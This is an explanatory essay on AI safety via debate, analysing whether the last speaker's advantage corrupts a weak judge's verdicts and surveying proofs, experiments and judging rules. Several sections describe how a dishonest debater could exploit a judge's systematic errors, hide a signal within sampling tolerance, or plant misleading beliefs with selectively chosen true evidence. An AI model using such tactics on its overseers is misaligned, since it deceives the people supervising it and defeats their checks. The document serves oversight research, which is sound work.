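# Whether adversarial debate exposes error when the last speaker tends to win

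## How a debate works and why the last speech might decide it

AI safety via debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems whose answers people cannot check. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who usually knows less than either of them picks a winner. The method is a form of scalable oversight, which studies how a weaker supervisor can judge the work of a more capable system. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and other researchers have since tested it with human and machine judges. The method depends on the judge getting closer to the truth by hearing both sides, which doesn't happen if the judge sides with whoever spoke last.

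Some readers believe whichever side they read last. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), Scott Alexander recalls reading *Ages in Chaos*, Immanuel Velikovsky's history of the ancient Near East, which academic historians reject. The book seemed obviously correct to him until he read the rebuttals, which made him wonder how he had ever believed it. The replies to those rebuttals won him back, and his opinion kept switching for several more rounds. Reading other fringe authors helped him more than continuing with the dispute, because some of them argued almost as well as Velikovsky for theories that could not all be true. He concluded that if false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, convincingness is no evidence either way, and a reader should keep the opinion he started with.

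### The debate game

In the game that Irving and colleagues describe, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." One debater's win is the other's loss. The debaters may choose their own answers, even the same one, so neither has to lie. Most experiments instead assign the correct answer to one debater and a wrong answer to the other, which lets the experimenters measure judge accuracy, the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer. When a debate depends on a single claim, the defender upholds it and the attacker disputes it.

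The verdict also serves as a reward in training. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) explains that the human rewards a system by approving its answer. One model can play both sides against itself, as Go programs do, and training strengthens whatever won. After training, the supervisor can ask the model for an answer without running a debate. A flaw in the judge therefore does more harm than a few wrong verdicts, because the model learns to exploit it. Researchers are still testing this use of debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether a weaker judge gives a stronger model's answer a better reward label after a debate than after seeing the answer alone.

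Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice says the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and the judge leans towards her. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks.

So far, the judge's opinion flips at every speech, as it did with Velikovsky and his critics. The difference is that this debate ends only when the debater who is behind no longer believes another statement would change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge feeling sure isn't enough to end it, because the judge may have felt sure of Bali before anyone mentioned the passport. Between strong debaters, then, the last speaker wins because the other side has run out of good replies.

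A fixed limit on the number of speeches weakens that reasoning. A claim's depth is the number of further rounds in which someone could still challenge and defend it, so a claim in the closing speech has a depth of zero. It may go unanswered because no answer exists or because the debate ended before the answer came, and the transcript looks the same in both cases. Irving and colleagues saw this danger and proposed asking for the judge's opinion after each statement as a check. They write that "the model is not working" if every new statement still swings the judge at the end of the debate.

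The debate proposal rests on a hypothesis, called the central claim, that in the debate game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. One reason to believe it is that a lie has to fit the facts around it. In one informal test, two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, the judge does not, and each player may reveal one pixel. Alice, who is honest, says that a small rectangle is centred on the cat's green eye. Bob, who must argue for a dog, says that the green is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each of Alice's replies forces Bob to invent something more specific, until they disagree about a single pixel that Alice can reveal.

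The honest player tended to win these games. According to OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a summary for general readers, the players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to give the liar a fair chance. Informal games about photographs are weak evidence about questions in general, and OpenAI acknowledges in the same summary that human judges may believe what they want to believe. Irving and colleagues treat the matter as an empirical question, though they also prove that perfect debaters can settle questions far too hard for the judge to answer alone, if the judge can check the end of the argument.

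Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* that a debater with the wrong answer may believe it rather than be lying, and could then argue for it as well as an honest opponent argues for the truth. Experiments that assign the sides therefore test whether a false answer is harder to defend, which is close to the central claim about lying but not identical to it.

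### How the last word could win

If the last speaker wins more often than the merits warrant, the reason could be the judging rule, the way the judge tends to pay attention, or the speaking order itself.

Competitive debaters lose credit for opposing arguments they leave unanswered. A strict version of that practice would count every claim as true unless someone refutes it, and every refutation as good unless someone refutes that. If each speech attacks the one before it, the final speech stands because nobody replies to it. The speech before it therefore fails, the one before that stands, and so on back to the opening. All of the last speaker's speeches survive and all of the opponent's fail, regardless of what either said. People dispute what a judge should infer from silence instead, but under this rule the last speaker wins if a passable reply is always available.

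In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski (2020) considers the possibility that every argument, even a sound one, has a "pseudo-defeater", a reply that is wrong but convinces the judge at first. A losing debater then has a reason to keep talking. Suppose a debater earns one point for a seeming refutation and loses one point if the opponent refutes it in turn, and the debate ends after any given speech with probability *p*. Even if the opponent is certain to refute the reply whenever the debate continues, the expected loss is only 1 − *p*, so a dishonest reply gains *p* points on average. Demski suggested a penalty of two points, which makes the reply lose points on average as long as *p* is below one half. He later conceded that he had given little argument for this scoring, since a judge facing a liar who can always find a convincing reply cannot tell honest play from dishonest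 play anyway.

A judge who follows no such rule may still give extra weight to what came last (recency) or first (primacy). Both resemble position bias, a judge's preference for an answer because of where it appears in the text. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that its language-model judges often preferred the answer in one position, and did so more in debates than in the other formats tested. Researchers can detect such habits by reordering the speeches or answers without changing their wording. A judge who weighs speeches badly may favour the opening speaker instead of the last.

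The remaining possibility is that the format itself favors the second debater, even when the judge is not at fault. In a sequential debate, the second debater sees the first debater's speech in each round before answering. Over three rounds, the second debater can respond to all three of the opponent's speeches, while the first can respond to only two. Carro and colleagues describe this as an unjustified advantage because the second debater gets one extra attack and a final word that nobody can refute. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about the final rebuttal.

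The original experiment by Irving and colleagues isolates this effect fairly well. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit. One argued for the true digit and the other tried to mislead the judge, an image classifier that saw only the single pixels they took turns revealing. The classifier received these pixels together, with no record of who had revealed which or when, so it could not favor a pixel for being revealed first or last. With four pixels in total, the honest side still won more often when it moved second (68.4% of games) than when it moved first (51.0%). Moving second cannot hurt in this game, because the second player can always ignore the first player's move and play as if it were moving first.

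The gap shrank when the liar had to name a false digit before play began. The honest side then won 86.7% of games when it moved second and 83.8% when it moved first. A liar committed to one false answer can no longer adapt the lie to the pixels already revealed, and most of the benefit of moving last seems to have come from being able to do so.

### Taking the last word away

In a simultaneous debate, both sides write each round's speech without seeing the other's. Neither side has the last word, though both closing speeches go unanswered. An experimenter can also show the judge the same two speeches in either order and average out any position bias. Carro and colleagues could not do this with their sequential debates, because the second speech replied to the first and the exchange made no sense in reverse. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026)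 used only simultaneous debates, citing evidence that the sequential form can bias the judge towards the second speaker.

Irving and colleagues had listed simultaneous speeches among their remedies, but warned that such a game may be noisier or harder to learn. They also suggested having the debaters argue the question twice, swapping places the second time, though this would double what the judge must read. Their third remedy was for the judge to give the disadvantaged side a head start, as Go gives the second player 6.5 extra points, but this needs a judge who awards scores and not just wins.

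Experimenters often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge may question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same situation as this judge. In Kenton and colleagues' version, the adviser argued for the correct answer half the time and for a wrong one the other half. A consultancy has no opponent to compete for the last word or to expose the adviser's errors.

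### Two measures

How often the judge is right and how often the last speaker wins are separate quantities. Let *a* be the chance that the correct side wins when it speaks last, and *b* the chance that it wins when it speaks first. Suppose the correct side speaks last in exactly half of the debates. Then

judge accuracy = (*a* + *b*) / 2

last speaker's win rate = (*a* + 1 − *b*) / 2

The term 1 − *b* appears because, when the correct side speaks first, the wrong side speaks last and wins whenever the correct side loses. The last-speaker advantage is the last speaker's win rate minus one half, or (*a* − *b*) / 2. Balancing the order is essential because, if the correct side always spoke last, both measures would equal *a*, and nobody could distinguish a perceptive judge from one who always votes for the last speaker.

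If *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, the last speaker wins every debate and the judge is right half the time. This matches Alexander's experience of reading pseudohistory, where whichever argument he read last convinced him. If *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.6, the last speaker wins 65% of debates, which is a sizeable order effect, but the judge is still right 75% of the time.

| Case | *a* | *b* | Judge accuracy | Last speaker's win rate |
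|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last word decides everything | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Order matters, but so do the merits | 90% | 60% | 75% | 65% |
| Irving and colleagues, four pixels, liar free to adapt | 68% | 51% | 60% | 59% |
| Irving and colleagues, four pixels, liar committed in advance | 87% | 84% | 85% | 51% |
| *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, no planted bias | 32% | 75% | 53.5% | 28.5% |

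The bottom row comes from *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), which balanced the speaking order and, in some debates, planted a bias in one side's favour. In the 72 cases without a planted bias, judges were right 75% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 32% when it spoke second. The first speaker won more than 70% of the time, which is the opposite of a last-speaker advantage if the second speaker counts as the last. The sample is small, but an order effect this large leaves accuracy barely above chance.

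An order effect limits accuracy but doesn't determine it. Since neither *a* nor *b* can exceed 1, accuracy can be at most 1 minus the size of the advantage, whichever speaker has it. If the last speaker wins 65% of debates, the judge could be right as often as 85% of the time, or only half the time (*a* = 0.65, *b* = 0.35). The absence of an order effect doesn't show that the judge is accurate either. A judge who tosses a coin has *a* = *b* = 0.5, so the last speaker has no advantage even though the verdict carries no information. The important quantity for training is how much more often a debater wins by arguing for the correct answer than by arguing for the wrong one. Averaged over both orders, that gap is *a* + *b* − 1, which is 50 percentage points in the table's second row and zero in its first.

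Speaking order also affects how much to trust a particular verdict. With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.6, a winning last speaker is right about 69% of the time, while a winning first speaker, who had the worse position, is right about 86% of the time. A supervisor who has measured both chances can give a first speaker's win more weight, which overall accuracy alone would not justify.

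## Proofs that the better case wins when the judge can check the final claim

If the correct side wins whether it speaks first or last, the last word gives no advantage. Irving and colleagues prove that this can happen when perfect debaters leave the judge one small claim to check. Each challenge forces the defender to replace a large claim with smaller ones. If the large claim is false, at least one of the smaller ones must be false too, and the attacker can challenge that one next.

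### Adding up a list

Suppose the debate is about the sum of the list 3, 8, 5, 9, 2, 7, 6, 4, which is 44. The judge can see the list but has time to add only one pair of numbers. The defender claims that the sum is 45.

The rules require the defender to support a total by giving the totals of the two halves. The first four numbers add up to 25, so he says 25 and 20. He could put the error in the first half or in both halves instead, but at least one total must be wrong, because the true totals add up to 44. If his totals didn't add up to 45, the attacker would ask the judge to add them and the debate would be over.

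The attacker disputes the 20. The defender has to split 2, 7, 6 and 4 into pairs, and he says that 2 and 7 make 9 and that 6 and 4 make 11. The attacker disputes the 11. The judge adds 6 and 4, finds 10, and rules against the defender.

The attacker won this debate because the defender's sum was wrong, not because he spoke last. Even if the defender had a closing speech and insisted on 11, the judge would still find 10. An honest defender would claim 44, then 25 and 19, then 9 and 10. The attacker would still have the last word, but whichever pair he disputed, the judge's addition would confirm the defender's numbers. On the two measures above, *a* and *b* are both 1, so the judge is always right and the last speaker wins exactly half of the debates.

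Nineteen challenges are enough to reduce a list of a million numbers to a single pair. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers below a very large number. The defender gives a count for each half of the range, and the attacker says which count is wrong. They then split that half in the same way, and continue until they disagree about one number, which the judge tests.

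### From a list to PSPACE

PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. One such question is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a turn limit. A judge working alone also has limited time, and can answer only the questions in the class P. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE contains far harder questions than P, though nobody has proved it.

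The halving method works for any computation of this kind. A computer with 100 bits of memory has about 10³⁰ possible states, so it can run for about that many steps without repeating itself. Nobody could read a record of every step, so the defender claims that the run ends in "yes" and names the computer's state at the halfway point. The attacker says which half contains an error, and the defender names the state in the middle of that half. They repeat this until, after about 100 challenges, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check by applying the computer's rules once. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues sketch this version of the argument in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026).

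The underlying mathematics is older than AI debate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of all-powerful advocates persuading a limited checker to 1981 work on abstract computers by Chandra and colleagues. Irving and colleagues call their result an analogy, since they replaced the human judge with an algorithm and don't expect practical AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. They take it as a sign that a judge's limits need not limit what he can supervise.

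### Speeches as "there is" and "for all"

Irving and colleagues state their proof in terms of logic. The judge, *H*, is a quick procedure that reads the question *q* and the speeches, and accepts or rejects. Alice wants *H* to accept and Bob wants it to reject. If only Alice speaks, she can win if some speech *x* makes *H* accept. If Bob replies with *y*, she needs an *x* that makes *H* accept for every possible *y*.

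The holiday question has this form: a destination is the best one if the judge prefers it to every alternative. If Alice names anything worse, Bob names something better and wins, so two speeches are enough for a judge who can rank any two destinations correctly. Longer debates add further layers.

| Speeches | Alice can win if | Questions that debate can settle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | *H* accepts *q* | P, which the judge can answer alone |
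| 1 | there is an *x* such that *H* accepts | NP, where the judge can check an answer but may be unable to find it |
| 2 | there is an *x* such that for all *y*, *H* accepts | the second level of the "polynomial hierarchy" |
| *n*, fixed in advance | there is an *x* such that for all *y* there is a *z* ..., *H* accepts | the *n*th level |
| growing with the length of the question | the same pattern, continued | PSPACE |

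If the whole statement is true, Alice can choose an *x* that makes the rest true, whatever Bob then says. If it is false, then whatever *x* Alice chooses, Bob has a reply that keeps it false. So the side that is right at the start can stay right until the last speech, when *H* checks the result. The last step of the proof is a textbook theorem that any question in PSPACE can take this form, with a quick final check and a number of speeches that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

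A fixed number of speeches limits how hard the questions can be. In the list debate, two challenges are enough for eight numbers, and each additional challenge doubles the length of the list the debate can handle. The defender could avoid the extra rounds by writing out every subtotal at once and letting the attacker point to a wrong one. This would work for a list of a million numbers, but not for a computation with 10³⁰ steps, because nobody could write them all down.

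Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this single long speech and single objection "cross-examination", and use it to measure how much a judge must read. If the judging procedure has *m* elementary steps, the judge must read log₂(*m*) + 3 bits. Most of these give the location of the alleged error, and the other three are the disputed result and its two inputs. The researchers estimate about 20 bits for a question a million bits long, which is close to the minimum for any question in which every bit matters. Harder questions can require more. If the number of steps is the cube of the question's length, their formula gives about 63 bits for a question of the same size.

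They also found that changing which side starts alters the number of bits the judge must read by at most one. Order can still decide the winner with some judges. If a judge awards the win to whoever names the larger number, the last speaker always wins, even though the judge is quick and reliable and both debaters can play perfectly. The theorem shows only that a suitable judge exists for each question, one whose final check depends on the answer. The image classifier in the digit game was not such a judge, which is why moving second could help there even between strong players.

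### Ending the debate one round too soon

Now suppose the list debate ends as soon as the attacker disputes the 20. The judge can use his one addition to confirm that 25 and 20 make 45. He could instead add 6 and 4 to get 10, but the defender has not made any claim about that pair, so the judge has nothing to compare the 10 with.

If the list had ended in 5 instead of 4, the true sum would have been 45. An honest defender would have said 45, then 25 and 20, and a dishonest attacker would have disputed the 20. The two debates would have had the same transcript, but a different debater would have been right. The judge can see which list he has, but he can't work out its total with one addition.

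The judge has to decide by a fixed rule. If he accepts every unanswered challenge, the attacker wins both debates, so *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. If he ignores every unproven challenge, the defender wins both, so *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. Under either rule, his verdict depends entirely on speaking order and he is right half the time, whereas with one more round he was always right.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct pairs of questions that differ in a single bit and have opposite answers, with one transcript that fits both. The first debater plays honestly throughout on one question, and the second does so on the other. A judge who never looks at the differing bit must give the same verdict on both questions, so one verdict is wrong. If the question has *n* bits that all matter, a judge who examines fewer than log₂(*n*) − 3 of the available bits gets at least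 7/16 of these cases wrong, while guessing would get half wrong.

A debater could also be allowed to argue that the question is too deep for the time available. Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate over a board game, limited to 100 moves. Alice says the game will take longer than that, then plays to delay the result while Bob tries to win quickly. If Bob can't win within 100 moves, Alice has justified her claim. A judge who accepted such claims without this kind of proof would soon get no answers, because pleading ignorance would always be the safest strategy.

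### Mistakes by the debaters and distractions for the judge

Perfect play is a demanding assumption, because one wrong choice by the honest side can lose the debate. If the attacker had disputed the 25 instead of the 20, the defender could have truthfully answered that it was 11 plus 14. The judge would have added up either of these parts and found it correct, and the liar would have won. An attacker who picks the false half 95% of the time has about a 38% chance of getting through 19 challenges without a mistake.

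An attacker who can't tell which half is false could choose at random, but each challenge would then halve his chance of catching the lie. Li and colleagues show that guessing works better when the defender claims more evidence than he needs. Suppose a majority of published papers would settle a question, and the defender says that two thirds of the papers support his side. If he is wrong about the majority, he must have misreported at least a quarter of the papers he counts as support, so checking one of those at random exposes him at least a quarter of the time. If he claims only 50 papers out of 99, a single error could overturn the majority, and the attacker might have to check all 50 to find it.

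Their protocol lets the attacker win by showing that the defender's claim depends on such a fine margin. The chance of catching a lie still falls with each level of the debate, so the debaters must repeat the procedure many times. Honest play then wins almost every time against any opposing strategy.

The PSPACE proof assumes that the best moves are available to the debaters, but a real system has to learn them. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) warns against concluding from the result that a human could supervise models solving problems this hard, and argues that research on oversight should centre on learning. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that no practical system would play perfectly, and that they had no solid argument about what nearly perfect play would look like. Debaters with limited computing power may also be unable to find the false step, a problem that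 *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses.

The judge also has to rule on the final claim alone. In the list debate, the liar's sums 25 + 20 = 45 and 9 + 11 = 20 are both correct, and only 6 + 4 = 11 is wrong. A judge who counted all three sums might give him the win. Irving and colleagues worry about a similar mistake in ordinary debates, where a judge may go on believing an emotionally powerful argument after the opponent has exposed a weaker one as misleading. They suggest giving judges explicit instructions, since many people would find it unnatural to decide a whole debate on one point.

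The same rule prevents a dishonest attacker from jumping between objections. In another of their examples, Alice says that a proof thousands of pages long is wrong and that its first mistake is in Lemma 23.8. If Bob defends the lemma, she can't move on to another one, because she has committed to the first mistake being there. Alice and Bob then narrow the dispute to a single inference, which the judge may be able to check without understanding all the terms in it. The authors say they don't know whether people can reliably check inferences this way.

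Some false claims have no false part for an opponent to attack. A defender who simulates a random process can choose the random events so that each step is plausible but the overall outcome is almost impossible. For example, any single coin toss may come up heads, but a record of 100 heads in a row misrepresents how a coin behaves. Irving and colleagues left this problem open.

### When the judge gets the final check wrong

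If the judge makes a random mistake in 10% of final checks, whichever side is right, the correct side wins 90% of debates, and speaking last still gives no advantage. The length of the debate doesn't matter, because the judge makes only one ruling. A majority vote among three such judges would be wrong only 2.8% of the time if their mistakes were independent.

An order effect can return if the judge's mistakes favour one speaking position. Suppose the judge believes the last speaker every time the speaker is right and 20% of the time the speaker is wrong. Then *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.8, so the judge is right 90% of the time and the last speaker wins 60% of debates.

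*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) allows for some error in its definition of a successful protocol. An honest defender of a true claim must win with probability at least *c*, and any defender of a false claim can win with probability at most *s*, where *c* is above one half and *s* is below it. If half of the claims are true, judge accuracy is at least (*c* + 1 − *s*) / 2. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* separates two causes of error. A check may pass a false claim even when a person performs it correctly, and the person may perform it incorrectly.

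Systematic mistakes are much more dangerous than random ones, because a debater can steer the debate towards them. Suppose the judge always thinks that 6 and 4 make 11 but adds the other three pairs correctly. A liar defending 45 can put his error in any of the four pairs, so he puts it in this one and wins. If the defender honestly claims 44, a dishonest attacker can challenge the same pair and win as well. So if the dishonest side knows the judge's weakness, the judge gets every debate about this list wrong.

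Longer debates give the dishonest side more chances to find a claim the judge gets wrong. A list of 1,024 numbers contains 512 final pairs, so a judge who consistently misjudges 1% of them gets about five wrong, and the dishonest side needs only one. A low error rate on ordinary questions is therefore not very reassuring. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) predicts that random errors will average out during training and treats systematic errors as the main concern, but acknowledges that nobody knows how low the rate of systematic errors must be.

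*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes a repair that assumes the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones. While Alice defends a claim, Bob may change the judge's answers to whatever he likes on up to that fraction of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any set of errors within that limit.

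The drawback is that some true claims become impossible to defend. The total of a list depends on every pair, so if Bob may rewrite the answer for even one pair, he can defeat an honest defender. According to the post, the fraction also has to refer to some population of questions, because a judge could be wrong on 1% of the questions people normally ask and on most of the strange ones that trained debaters choose to put to him. In the comments, a reader asked how to measure ε when there are often no known answers to compare with the judge's. The reply was that more time and expertise can sometimes produce better answers for comparison, and that developers might otherwise raise ε until the system stops making progress and then lower it a little.

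Debate also doesn't help if the final choice is as hard as the original question. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proves a limit for debates that end with the judge choosing between two answers. If he almost always picks one of the two, the accuracy of debate can hardly exceed his accuracy at that choice, which is close to one half for a weak judge. This is consistent with the PSPACE result, where the judge succeeds because the debate replaces a question he can't answer with one he can.

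### Steering the judge with true evidence

A debater may influence the judge's other beliefs even when the judge reaches the right verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a debater who wants to win and has a second aim that the judge doesn't know about. A true claim often has several sound arguments for it, and the debater can choose the one that serves both aims.

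Their example is a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater who also wants to suggest that poor maintenance caused the damage can select evidence that proves the danger and also points to that cause. The evidence is true and the verdict is correct, so the opponent has no false statement to attack. *Unexploitable search* had described the same weakness in AI training, where a system can exploit the choice between solutions when many correct ones satisfy the reward.

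Holland and colleagues analyse this in a debate about a computation that involves chance, using an existing protocol for doubly-efficient debate. The defender claims that a procedure outputs "yes" with probability at least two thirds. At each step, he reports the probability that the next bit in the procedure's record is 1. Both debaters contribute to the random number that decides the bit, so the defender can't choose random outcomes that favour him. The attacker may stop the debate and dispute a report, and the judge then estimates that one probability by repeated sampling.

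Because samples vary, the judge has to tolerate small differences, and the defender can hide a signal within that tolerance. He adds Δ to every report if some hidden fact is true and subtracts Δ if it is false. Against an honest attacker, as long as Δ is below 1/(16*d*), the defender's chance of winning provably stays within about 1.4 percentage points of the true probability that the procedure outputs "yes". Here *d* is at least 150, and it is larger when small errors in individual steps can change the final answer more.

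The transcript gives the judge information about the hidden fact that grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, where *T* is the number of rounds, until it reaches a limit set by the initial uncertainty about the fact. Larger shifts reveal more per round, but the attacker is more likely to catch them. With *d* = 150, the largest shift Δ that the theorem protects is about 0.0004, so Δ²*T* reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million rounds. The formula gives a minimum, so the signal could become clear sooner, but the proof doesn't show that it would in a debate of ordinary length.

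The theorem is about revealing a hidden fact. Giving the judge a false belief comes up only in a footnote, as another aim a debater might have. But the protection for small shifts doesn't depend on the signal being true, so a debater could send a misleading signal just as safely. In the bridge example, overloading might have caused most of the damage. An argument that mentioned only the rust could still prove the bridge unsafe and leave the judge blaming the maintenance crew.

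As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the attacker dispute the average of the last *W* reports as well as a single report. Random errors tend to cancel out in an average, but a steady shift does not. With this check, a defender who shifts his reports by at least 1/(*d*√*W*) wins at most 1 debate in 150, while one who reports honestly on a true claim still wins at least 60%. The window must be longer than 256 rounds to catch shifts that the theorem would otherwise protect, and the judge must sample more as it grows. The check catches only inaccurate reports, so it wouldn't expose a debater who accurately described the rust but left out the lorries.

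## What a judge should conclude from an unanswered argument

When a judge can't check the last claim in a debate, he has to decide what to conclude from the lack of an answer. In school debating, the *General Debate Judge Guide*, a handout for tournament judges, tells them to treat an unanswered argument as true even if they disagree with it. The students didn't choose their sides, and the rule stops the judge from settling the debate with his own opinions.

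### Odd and even numbers of speeches

Suppose a judge applies this rule strictly, to replies as well as claims, in a debate of *N* speeches. The defender opens with the claim and gives the odd-numbered speeches, the attacker gives the even-numbered ones, and every speech after the first attacks the one before it. As described earlier, all of the last speaker's speeches survive, so the opening claim stands, and the defender wins, exactly when *N* is odd, whatever either side says. On the two measures from the first section, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so the judge is right half the time.

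This result depends on both sides always having a reply that passes. Suppose the honest side always has one, but the dishonest side finds one only with probability *q* on each turn. The honest side then wins every debate in which it speaks last. If the dishonest side speaks last and needs *k* replies, it wins with probability *q*^*k*, assuming that turns are independent. With *q* = 0.9, the dishonest side wins 73% of debates that require three replies, but only 12% of those that require twenty. Longer debates therefore help only if the dishonest side sometimes has no reply that passes.

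Tournament judges usually apply the rule less mechanically than this. Under the *General Debate Judge Guide*, a debater who leaves an argument unanswered loses that argument but not necessarily the debate, since the judge still weighs it against the others. NCFCA's *Team Policy Debate Judge Reminders and FAQs* (2025), written for a Christian debating league, reminds judges that speakers have limited time and may reasonably ignore a lesser point.

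Many formats also forbid new arguments near the end. American policy debate has eight speeches, and the last four may only continue arguments from the first four. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a 2026 post by a former high-school debater, recommends a similar structure for AI debates, to stop critics from saving their best objection for the final turn. The ban would prevent that, but the last speaker could still give a bad answer to an old argument. The ban would also rule out the list-sum debate, where the defender has to state new subtotals in every round. In the comments, another former debater suggests allowing a new argument if it responds directly to something new from the opponent.

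The World Universities Debating Championships' *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023) takes a different approach to speeches that nobody had a chance to answer. The last speaker may not add new arguments but may explain an old one in a new way. The judge then has to estimate how well the explanation would have stood up to a reply. The manual treats this estimate as a last resort, because judges should compare what the teams said rather than substitute their own analysis.

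A judge can sensibly ask how the opponent would have replied to an unanswered argument, and whether that reply would have been sound. But a judge supervising a more capable AI system often can't work this out, and if he could, he would have little need for the opponent.

### Games that end when nobody can reply

In some formal games of argument, the last speaker always wins and deserves to. The German logician Paul Lorenzen began developing one such game in the late 1950s. A defender asserts a statement and an attacker challenges it. The logical form of the statement determines which moves are legal, and the defender may assert a basic fact only if the attacker has already asserted it. A player who has no legal move on his turn loses.

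Suppose the defender asserts "if it is raining, then it is raining". To challenge an "if" statement, the attacker has to assert its first half, in this case that it is raining. The defender now asserts the same thing, which the rules allow because the attacker has just said it, and the attacker has no move left. If the original statement had been "if it is raining, then the street is wet", the defender would have had no reply, because the attacker never said the street was wet. The defender can force a win exactly when the statement is true as a matter of logic.

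Dung (1995) built an influential theory of argumentation around the saying "The one who has the last word laughs best". The theory leaves out the content of arguments and records only which arguments attack which others. A judge accepts an argument if he has rejected all its attackers, and rejects it if he has accepted at least one of them.

For example, consider three arguments about whether a ferry will sail tonight:

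- A: The timetable lists a sailing at nine, so the ferry will sail.
- B: The company cancels sailings in strong winds, and the forecast is for strong winds.
- C: That forecast is for the open sea, and the ferry stays in a sheltered channel.

If these are all the relevant arguments, nothing attacks C, so the judge accepts it. He then rejects B and accepts A. In a game played to the end, the defender says A, the attacker says B, and the defender says C. The defender, who is right, speaks last because the attacker has no reply to C.

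| Debate stops after | Last speaker | Verdict | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Defender | The ferry will sail | Yes |
| B | Attacker | The ferry will not sail | No |
| C | Defender | The ferry will sail | Yes |

If time runs out after B, the attacker speaks last and wins, even though C would have refuted him. The judge has wrongly treated "nobody has answered B" as "nobody can answer B". Stopping after A gives the correct verdict only by luck, because the judge has heard nothing about the wind.

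More generally, suppose the complete chain has *L* arguments and there is time for only *N* of them. The verdict is correct if *N* and *L* are both odd or both even, and wrong otherwise. The judge can count the arguments he has heard, but he doesn't know how many more there could have been.

Real disputes also branch and loop. A defender may face several attacks on the same claim and needs an answer to whichever one the attacker chooses. Two witnesses may each call the other a liar, and Dung's theory then lets the judge leave both accusations undecided. One game based on the theory handles loops by forbidding the defender to repeat an argument. A witness whose only answer is to repeat his accusation runs out of moves and loses, but the loss shows only that he hasn't established his claim.

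These games avoid the problem of the last word by fixing the full set of arguments and attacks in advance. In an AI debate, the judge has to decide whether a reply refutes the speech before it. If every argument has a wrong but convincing reply, as Demski feared, the debaters never run out of replies, and even removing the time limit doesn't solve the problem.

### How much credit silence deserves

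In a July 2020 online discussion about judging AI debates, Demski objected to the debating rule because it rewards whoever gets the last word. He had considered the rule only because more natural ways of judging also seemed to fail.

The most natural rule for a judge is to hear both sides and vote for the answer that seems more likely to be true. Demski thought this would give debaters too little reason to argue well. A judge who distrusts both debaters learns almost nothing from claims he can't check, such as subtotals in a calculation, so debaters have little reason to provide them. Trusting the debaters creates another problem. A well-trained first debater that can choose its answer freely will usually choose the right one, and the judge will come to expect this. He may then dismiss the second debater's objections as probable lies, including those that expose real mistakes.

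He also considered a rule that the first debater to say something recognisably false loses. This punishes lying, but it also makes every extra statement a risk. In a dialogue Demski invented, one debater announces a total and refuses to support it. Its opponent announces a different total, gives subtotals, and objects that both sides are supposed to give them so that whoever is lying gets caught. The first debater replies that no rule requires subtotals. It wins because the judge can't tell which total is right and trusts the debater who answered first.

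Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, replied that the judge should consider how much time was left when nobody objected. If there was time for a challenge and *N* further rounds, the judge should assume the debaters could have defended their unchallenged statements for *N* rounds. If no time was left, the judge should assume nothing and make his best guess from what he has read. Christiano also wanted the judge to favour a debater who gives reasons over one who gives none, unless the opponent challenges those reasons. Under that rule, a debater who refused to provide subtotals would lose.

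In the ferry example, a judge who followed this advice would give B no extra credit for being the last thing he heard. He would have to rely on what he knows about ferries and wind. He might still decide wrongly, but the attacker wouldn't win automatically by speaking last.

An opponent's silence is evidence that an argument is sound only if the opponent had a chance to reply. Suppose the judge initially thinks an argument is equally likely to be sound or unsound. With one round left, the opponent objects to 80% of unsound arguments and, for tactical reasons, to 30% of sound ones. The opponent therefore leaves 70% of sound arguments and 20% of unsound ones unanswered, so an unanswered argument is sound with probability 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2), or about 78%. If the argument is made in the final speech, the opponent can't reply whether it is sound or not, so the probability stays at 50%.

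Extra rounds could make silence more informative. They might let the opponent object successfully to 95% of unsound arguments and discourage all but 10% of objections to sound ones. An unanswered argument would then be sound about 95% of the time. These percentages are only illustrative. Christiano described what a judge can infer at each depth as an open research problem, and he hoped the inferences would get stronger as depth increased.

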